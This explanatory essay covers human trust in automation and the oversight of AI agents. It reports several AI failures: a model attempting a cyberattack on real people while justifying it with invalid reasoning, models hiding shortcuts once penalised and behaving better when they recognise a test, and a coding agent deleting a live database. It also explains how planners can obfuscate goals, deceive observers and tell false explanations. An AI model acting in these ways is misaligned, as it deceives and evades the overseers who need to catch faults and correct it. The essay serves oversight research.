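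Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A person may trust the robot at the packing table but fetch the tape themselves because giving the order takes longer. They may also accept help from a robot they distrust because they are too busy to refuse it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

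We can't infer from a higher trust rating that people will accept more advice, or from a higher acceptance rate that they accept the right advice. Suppose a robot makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them good, and two people each accept 80. One accepts exactly the good ones. The other chooses at random and, on average, accepts 16 bad ones and rejects 16 good ones. Both people have an acceptance rate of 80%, which matches the robot's reliability.

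Lee and See describe trust as having good *resolution* if it rises and falls with the system's ability, and high *specificity* if it differs between functions or moments. Someone who knows that a robot reads printed labels well but handwriting badly can check only the handwritten ones. An overall trust score can't show whether they do this.

### Surprise in the cockpit

Airline pilots were among the first to supervise automation that could carry out a long task almost alone. A Flight Management System can fly an aircraft from take-off to landing. It has many *modes*, and the same input can have different effects depending on the mode. Pilots select some modes, but the system also changes mode without a new command, for example when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or comes close to an unsafe state.

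An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its crew didn't expect, or doesn't do something they expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew has an incomplete picture of how it works, and the displays show little about what it will do next.

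The 1990 crash at Bangalore had all of these features, according to Sarter and Woods (1993), *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. At that distance, the input also switched the aircraft to a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the system maintained speed by descending steeply, ignoring the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

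Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator, on an hour-long flight designed to expose gaps in their understanding. Before the flight, they asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

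During the approach, the experimenters cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice. Seven pilots also entered a new target at least once without switching on a mode that would act on it. Sarter and Woods note that a human colleague given a new target would understand that it was meant to be reached.

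These mismatches can last because the wrong mode often produces the right behaviour for a while. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered a mismatch when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. At the packing table, a robot set up for the wrong kit would still fetch the tape first, so the person would learn of the mistake only when the robot set off on its next errand.

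Experience doesn't necessarily correct a person's misunderstanding of the system either. Pilots could get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods, so they rarely reached the limits of their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. The simulator results don't show how often such errors occur in normal flying, because the researchers chose unusual situations, and the pilots described the aborted take-off instead of performing it. But a language-model agent that works for hours and reports at the end meets the same three conditions.

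### Advisers that are sometimes wrong

Someone who receives advice sees each suggestion and has to judge it, whereas a pilot has to notice what the automation is doing. Manisha Natarajan and Matthew Gombolay studied such judgements in two experiments, one with 75 people in person and one with 120 online. The tasks were a maths quiz and the card-matching game Concentration, and the advisers were sometimes wrong. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by counting the poor suggestions people accepted and the correct ones they rejected.

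Natarajan reports that trust and reliance both depended significantly on how human-like people found the adviser and on how it responded after giving bad advice, for example by apologising or by holding the user accountable. People can't judge from either of these whether the next suggestion is right, so a designer who makes an unreliable adviser more likeable may raise people's trust without giving them a reason for it. Apologies also aren't a dependable way to restore trust, since other experiments have found mixed results.

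*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) illustrates why it helps to measure trust and reliance separately. Its first experiment compared a human partner with an AI and a robot. The human partner received higher trust ratings (standardised effect 0.16, p = 0.01), but the effect on reliance was not significant (0.12, p = 0.07). The two effects are too similar in size for the experiment to establish a real difference between them. Waiting had a much larger effect, reducing trust in slow partners (−0.73).

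A delay can also be useful. In Natarajan and Gombolay's experiments, people accepted fewer poor suggestions when the adviser waited before giving them, even when people couldn't check their decision immediately. One likely reason is that they had time to think of their own answer. *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, a dissertation, found a similar benefit from "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements and make people think when they decide. But every delay also holds up good advice, and if waiting lowers trust in general, people may reject more of that advice too. A robot could limit this problem by waiting only when it is unsure or when a mistake would be serious.

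Explanations may help some people more than others. In a preliminary study, *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2023), 36 people played Mastermind, a game about working out a hidden colour code, with a robot that suggested guesses. Explanations of which features mattered most to a suggestion made good players less likely to accept bad suggestions and less likely to reject good ones. Among weaker players, the explanations reduced only the rejection of good suggestions, perhaps because these players found it harder to tell a good reason from a bad one. The groups were small, since only about 12 people would have seen each of the three types of explanation, and the researchers then divided them by skill.

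Natarajan and colleagues want the robot to estimate each player's trust and skill, then explain only when the benefit justifies the effort of reading the explanation. This resembles how Bayes-POMCP estimates compliance, except that the robot also considers how well the person would do without it.

### When a better version makes a worse team

People who learn when an AI adviser makes mistakes can check its work selectively, but an update can make what they learned wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has used an AI for a year and learned to trust its advice about elderly patients. If a new version is more accurate overall but makes new mistakes with elderly patients, the doctor will accept those mistakes, and the team may do worse than before.

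Suppose the packing robot has to read 70 printed labels and 30 handwritten ones. The person has learned that it reads print perfectly, so they check only the handwritten labels, and they correct every error they check. The numbers are illustrative:

| Version | Printed labels right | Handwritten labels right | Robot alone | Robot and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 15 | 85 | 100 |
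| More accurate update | 63 | 29 | 92 | 93 |
| Compatible update | 70 | 20 | 90 | 100 |

The more accurate update makes seven mistakes on printed labels, which the person no longer checks. Telling the person about the change would only partly help. If they checked the printed labels and accepted the handwritten ones, the team would get 99 right, but they would have to check 70 labels instead of 30.

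Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what people have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

If the more accurate update still reads the 15 handwritten labels that the old version could read, its compatibility is (63 + 15) ÷ 85, or 92%. The other update scores 100%. To produce compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues penalize the new version during training for mistakes that the old version didn't make. A stronger penalty generally makes the new version less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) aims to improve this trade-off by adapting the penalty to individual users, because a new mistake matters most to people who often encounter that kind of case.

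The table also shows that a compatible update helps the person only if they learn where the robot has improved. After the update, the robot reads five more labels, but the person gains nothing from this while they keep checking all the handwritten ones. Learning what has improved is probably harder with a language-model agent than with a label reader, because an update may change many skills at once and the user can't easily list them.

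### Conforming until the person stops checking

A robot can also deliberately change its behaviour as trust grows. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and colleagues (2021) consider a robot that does a series of tasks for a supervisor who may watch and intervene. While trust is low, the robot chooses plans the supervisor expects, even if they are less efficient. Once trust is high enough, the supervisor watches less, and the robot can choose more efficient plans that would have looked wrong to the supervisor.

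In the earlier delivery example, the route through the storeroom had a cost of 8 and the expected route a cost of 14. Suppose a supervisor who sees the robot enter the storeroom always calls it back, which raises the total to 20. If T is the person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they watch with probability 1 − T, then:

expected cost of the storeroom route = 8T + 20(1 − T) = 20 − 12T

For a single trip, the storeroom is better when T is above 0.5. But the robot also has to consider how each trip affects the next. Suppose T is 0.6, an expected trip raises it to 0.8, being called back lowers it to 0.4, and an unwatched trip leaves it unchanged.

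| Choice for the first trip | Cost of first trip | Expected cost of second trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 12.8 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| Expected route | 14 | 10.4 | 24.4 |

The robot should do what the person expects on the first trip to protect their trust for later trips, even though using the storeroom would be better for that trip alone. On the last trip, it should use the storeroom because there are no later trips for which it needs to protect trust.

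Zahedi and colleagues treat these choices as a planning problem one level above the individual tasks, with the supervisor's trust as part of the state. They also tested their model with people. Such an experiment can show whether trust and monitoring change as the model predicts, but not that supervisors are right to monitor less in general, because that depends on whether the robot's own model of the task is correct.

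If the robot's model is correct, this approach can benefit both the robot and the person. The person wrongly thought the storeroom was a bad route and would have wasted time calling the robot back. By conforming to the person's expectations for a while, the robot prevents those interruptions and leaves the person free for other work.

But the person's trust grew while the robot was using a different route, so they have learned nothing about the storeroom. Suppose the storeroom floor is dangerously slippery on one trip in ten, and the robot can't detect this. At T = 0.8 the robot goes through the storeroom every time, and the person is watching on only one dangerous trip in five. As with the incompatible update, the new risk appears where the person has stopped looking, but here the robot switched routes when it did because of that.

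A system could use the same calculation to choose a plan that benefits its maker at the user's expense. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in the preface to their book that "trust can be weaponized", and that a system able to model people's beliefs could also manipulate them. A supervisor can limit the damage by continuing to check some trips at random, no matter how well the earlier ones went.

The robot could also explain the storeroom route at the start. In the earlier example, explaining it added less to the cost than a single trip by the expected route. If the supervisor accepts and remembers the explanation, the robot can take the storeroom route from the first trip onward, and the supervisor knows which route they are trusting it to take.

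## What can an overseer learn from behaviour that matches expectations?

People who work beside a robot want few surprises because each one interrupts the work, but a surprise may teach a lot to someone deciding whether the robot is fit to use, since it can be the first visible sign of a fault. Often the same person does both jobs. The supervisor of the delivery robot was its partner while waiting for a kit and its overseer when deciding whether to watch the next trip.

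The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that an overseer needs to be able to tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The overseer can then catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Methods for matching expectations mainly serve the partner. They make a robot choose a plan partly because it looks right, so the plan's looking right is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

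### What a match is worth

Suppose that 10% of delivery robots have a fault, such as a wrong idea of what damages a parcel. When the robots make no effort to conform, sound ones show the expected plan 80% of the time and faulty ones 30%. By Bayes' rule:

chance of a fault after an expected plan = (0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 4%

chance of a fault after a surprise = (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 28%

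Now suppose the maker tunes all the robots to match expectations. Sound robots then show the expected plan 98% of the time, and faulty robots show it 95% of the time. In the last row of the table, the tuning affects only the sound robots. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Robots | Expected plan if sound | Expected plan if faulty | Chance of a fault after an expected plan | Chance of a fault after a surprise |
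|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 80% | 30% | 4% | 28% |
| All tuned | 98% | 95% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Tuning affects only sound robots | 98% | 30% | 3.3% | 80% |

Once the maker has tuned all the robots, the overseer learns almost nothing from an expected plan. A surprising plan is still informative, but rare. An overseer who inspects a robot whenever one trip looks odd would have found 70% of the faulty robots before the tuning and finds 5% afterwards. The overseer now needs 32 expected plans in a row to lower the chance of a fault to 4%, where one used to be enough. The figure of 32 assumes that each trip tests the robot independently. If the fault appears only with fragile parcels, the overseer learns nothing about it from a month of deliveries without them.

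As the last row shows, matching expectations doesn't have to harm oversight. It does when faulty robots match them too, which explicable planning tends to cause. The explicability score measures only how close a plan is to one the person expects, so it pushes every robot toward the expected plan, whatever is wrong with the robot's model. For example, when the office robot carried cups and electronic devices separately to look sensible, its overseer lost a clue that the robot's model might give too little weight to spills.

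### Hiding a goal with the same mathematics

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent whose plan matches expectations perfectly may achieve the goal the observer has in mind while really pursuing another. For example, a robot might fetch the bandages while also recording the contents of the medicine cabinet for its maker. The paper treats research on privacy and deception as addressing the same problem as research on interpretable behaviour, from the opposite side.

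Sreedharan and colleagues develop this for robots with an adversary, such as someone who would interfere if they knew the goal. A legible planner looks for actions that leave the observer with few possible goals. An obfuscating planner runs the same search but accepts a plan only if at least k goals remain possible, one real and the rest decoys.

An adversary with a copy of the planner could still try each goal in turn and see which one produces the behaviour they saw. A more secure version therefore picks one of the possible goals at random, plans for it, and then follows a plan to the real goal that looks the same to the observer. With four goals, even an adversary with unlimited computing power has at most a 25% chance of identifying the real one, provided the goals are independent. If the adversary already knows the goal, the robot can hide its route instead. It uses the distance measures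 from explicable planning to find very different plans that the observer can't tell apart.

Deception goes further and makes a false goal look the most likely. The robot needs a model of how the observer infers goals, and a legible robot already has one. Suppose the bandages and the wrench are each 10 steps from the robot and 6 steps from each other. The robot walks to the wrench and then turns towards the bandages, its real goal. An observer who compares wasted steps will favour the wrench until the robot is 3 steps from the bandages. Sreedharan and colleagues note that deception is hard to keep up when the observer can see everything, because the robot has to finish at its real goal.

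How much an observer learns therefore depends heavily on what they can see. In the book's example, a truck has to deliver two packages, and there are two at factory A and two at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but an adversary can't. If the truck takes both packages from factory A, only the friendly observer knows which two it has. If it takes one from each factory, neither observer knows. The same mathematics applies if the overseer is in the adversary's position. An agent's work could be clear to a user watching the screen but ambiguous to an auditor reading a short log.

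Explanations can mislead similarly. Model reconciliation allows only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Without that rule, the same search would find the smallest claim, true or false, that makes the robot's plan look best. The robot could justify a trip past the tools by saying that a pallet is blocking the aisle, even if there is no pallet. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their technique could generate lies. They add that white lies might help a team, but that the ethics would need careful thought.

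A system can also give bad reasons without being designed to. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an Anthropic model, during an AISI test, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Whether or not this counts as deception, an overseer who accepted the stated reason would have been wrong about the danger.

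### Keeping some of the evidence

A designer can make the robot easy to work with and still leave the overseer something to check. Legible movement helps because it indicates the robot's goal early. If the robot appears to be heading for the bandages and then opens the medicine cabinet, the overseer can investigate the mismatch. But legible movement only helps an observer distinguish between the goals they are already considering, and those wouldn't include secretly recording the cabinet's contents.

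True explanations help if someone checks some of them. Suppose an overseer uses a camera to check one explanation in ten, chosen at random. If the robot falsely blames a pallet on 20 trips, the overseer has an 88% chance of catching it at least once.

The designer can also limit how far the robot may depart from its own best plan, as the maximum cost did when it kept the delivery robot off the unsafe route. If a robot's own best plan is very strange, the limit stops it from hiding this by copying the expected plan. If the limit meant that sound robots matched expectations 90% of the time and faulty ones 50%, seeing an expected plan would lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of a fault to 6%, and seeing a surprising one would raise it to 36%. However, the robot measures the departure with its own costs, which may be where the fault is.

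A better option is for the planner to record the plan it would have chosen if expectations had no weight. The partner sees the plan adjusted to expectations, while the overseer compares the recorded plan with what a sound robot should do. If the record is accurate, the overseer recovers the original 4% and 28%. This should take little extra computation for a planner like MEGA, which already compares each plan's cost with that of the robot's best plan.

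It is much harder to find out what a language-model agent would have done if it weren't trying to match expectations, because it has no separate weight on expectations that a designer could set to zero. The overseer could ask the agent, but training may have shaped its answer to look right as well.

### When training rewards the appearance

Google published an example of this kind of shaping in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

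*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's longer safety report. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model's training. During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, these words stayed about as common as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

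An overseer who followed only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

This result shows that pressure on what an overseer looks at can improve appearances while the behaviour gets worse. It is about written reasoning, so it doesn't show that explicable planners hide faults. Explicable planning does apply this kind of pressure deliberately, although its designer can see and change the weight.

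*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a more general argument about an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule adds 10 to the reward and the penalty for being caught is 20. If the monitor catches 40% of violations, the expected penalty is 8, so training favours breaking the rule. If it catches 60%, the expected penalty is 12, so training favours obeying it.

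Baum argues that better monitors help but don't solve the problem, because further training can also make the agent better at avoiding them. This is an analysis of incentives, so we can't use it to estimate how often real training has this effect. The argument applies to plan matching whenever the reward depends on a person finding a plan acceptable, because a plan that only looks right then gets the same reward as one that is right.

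### Systems that recognise a test

Baum adds that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during safety training. Similarly, a system that can recognise its overseers' tests could behave as they expect only during those tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of episodes in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

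A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

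*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used one environment, and peralice calls the research very tentative. If the same rates held elsewhere, announcing tests would make Fable 5.2's shortcuts look about five times rarer than they are.

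When a system recognises a test, it changes its actions and not just what it says about them, so this case is closer to plan matching than Google's result is. It most resembles the trust-aware delivery robot, which took the expected route while its supervisor was likely to be watching. However, that robot's designers chose this behaviour and could inspect the rule.

Passing a test can even be evidence that a system is faulty. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being faulty. Suppose also that faulty systems recognise the test and show the expected plan 95% of the time, while sound ones behave as they always do and show it 80% of the time. Seeing the expected plan then raises the chance that the system is faulty to about 12%. An overseer would learn more by sampling ordinary work without notice, as long as the system can't tell which samples someone will examine.

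### Approving what an agent does

Users of language-model agents act as overseers whenever an agent asks for permission. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. One request to reorganise a program's login code can lead to dozens of prompts, and Wang and colleagues argue that people end up clicking "OK" automatically.

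This problem is plausible, but it's unclear how common it is with agents because they give no measured rate. They compare it to browser security warnings, which they say people click through without reading more than 90% of the time, but the study they cite is about security analysts' views of alarms.

The number of prompts matters because an approval provides no evidence if the person didn't read the prompt. Suppose people catch 80% of harmful requests when they read the prompts, but they read only half of the prompts. Then 60% of harmful requests get through. If showing fewer prompts led people to read them all, 20% would get through.

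A model could reduce the number of prompts by predicting the user's answers. Wang and colleagues report that a research system called AutoPermissions predicted approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. At that accuracy, it would get four or five predictions wrong on average in a task with 30 prompts. Accuracy means little unless we know how often people approve. If a user would refuse 10 of 100 requests, a predictor that always answered "approve" would be 90% accurate even though it approved all 10 unwanted requests.

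Such a predictor could reasonably draft permission rules for the user to edit, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Its accuracy wouldn't justify letting it approve actions on its own, especially ones that are hard to undo. It predicts what people click, so if it learned from approvals that people gave without reading the requests, it would repeat them. And if an agent used it to find actions that the user was likely to approve, the approvals would become weak evidence for the same reason that expected plans are.

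Wang and colleagues also propose settling ambiguity before the agent starts, as plan mode does, and checking the request for excessive permissions at the same time. They cite a study of programming agents in which asking for clarification improved success by up to 74%.

Limits that the user sets in advance also give an overseer better evidence, because they can't have been adjusted to fit what the agent later did, so any departure is easier to see. Ordinary software can also enforce a definite limit, such as a ban on changing the live customer database. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

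New subtasks appear as the agent works, so not everything can be settled in advance. Wang and colleagues also favour run-time approval, but only for risky actions. In controlled experiments, a system of this kind, RTBAS, blocked every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted the approach. Wang and colleagues haven't tested their wider proposals with users.

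### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The Act sets the start dates for this requirement elsewhere.

The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do it must be able to:

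- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

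The EU AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this difficulty and note that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. A warning in a manual might make overseers aware of the bias without changing how many prompts they read.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for the overseers of high-risk systems to be able to detect unexpected performance. It doesn't mention systems that adjust their plans to match what overseers expect, which leave less unexpected performance to detect. A stop button is of little use to an overseer who never sees a reason to press it. A record of the plans the system would otherwise have chosen could reveal such a reason.
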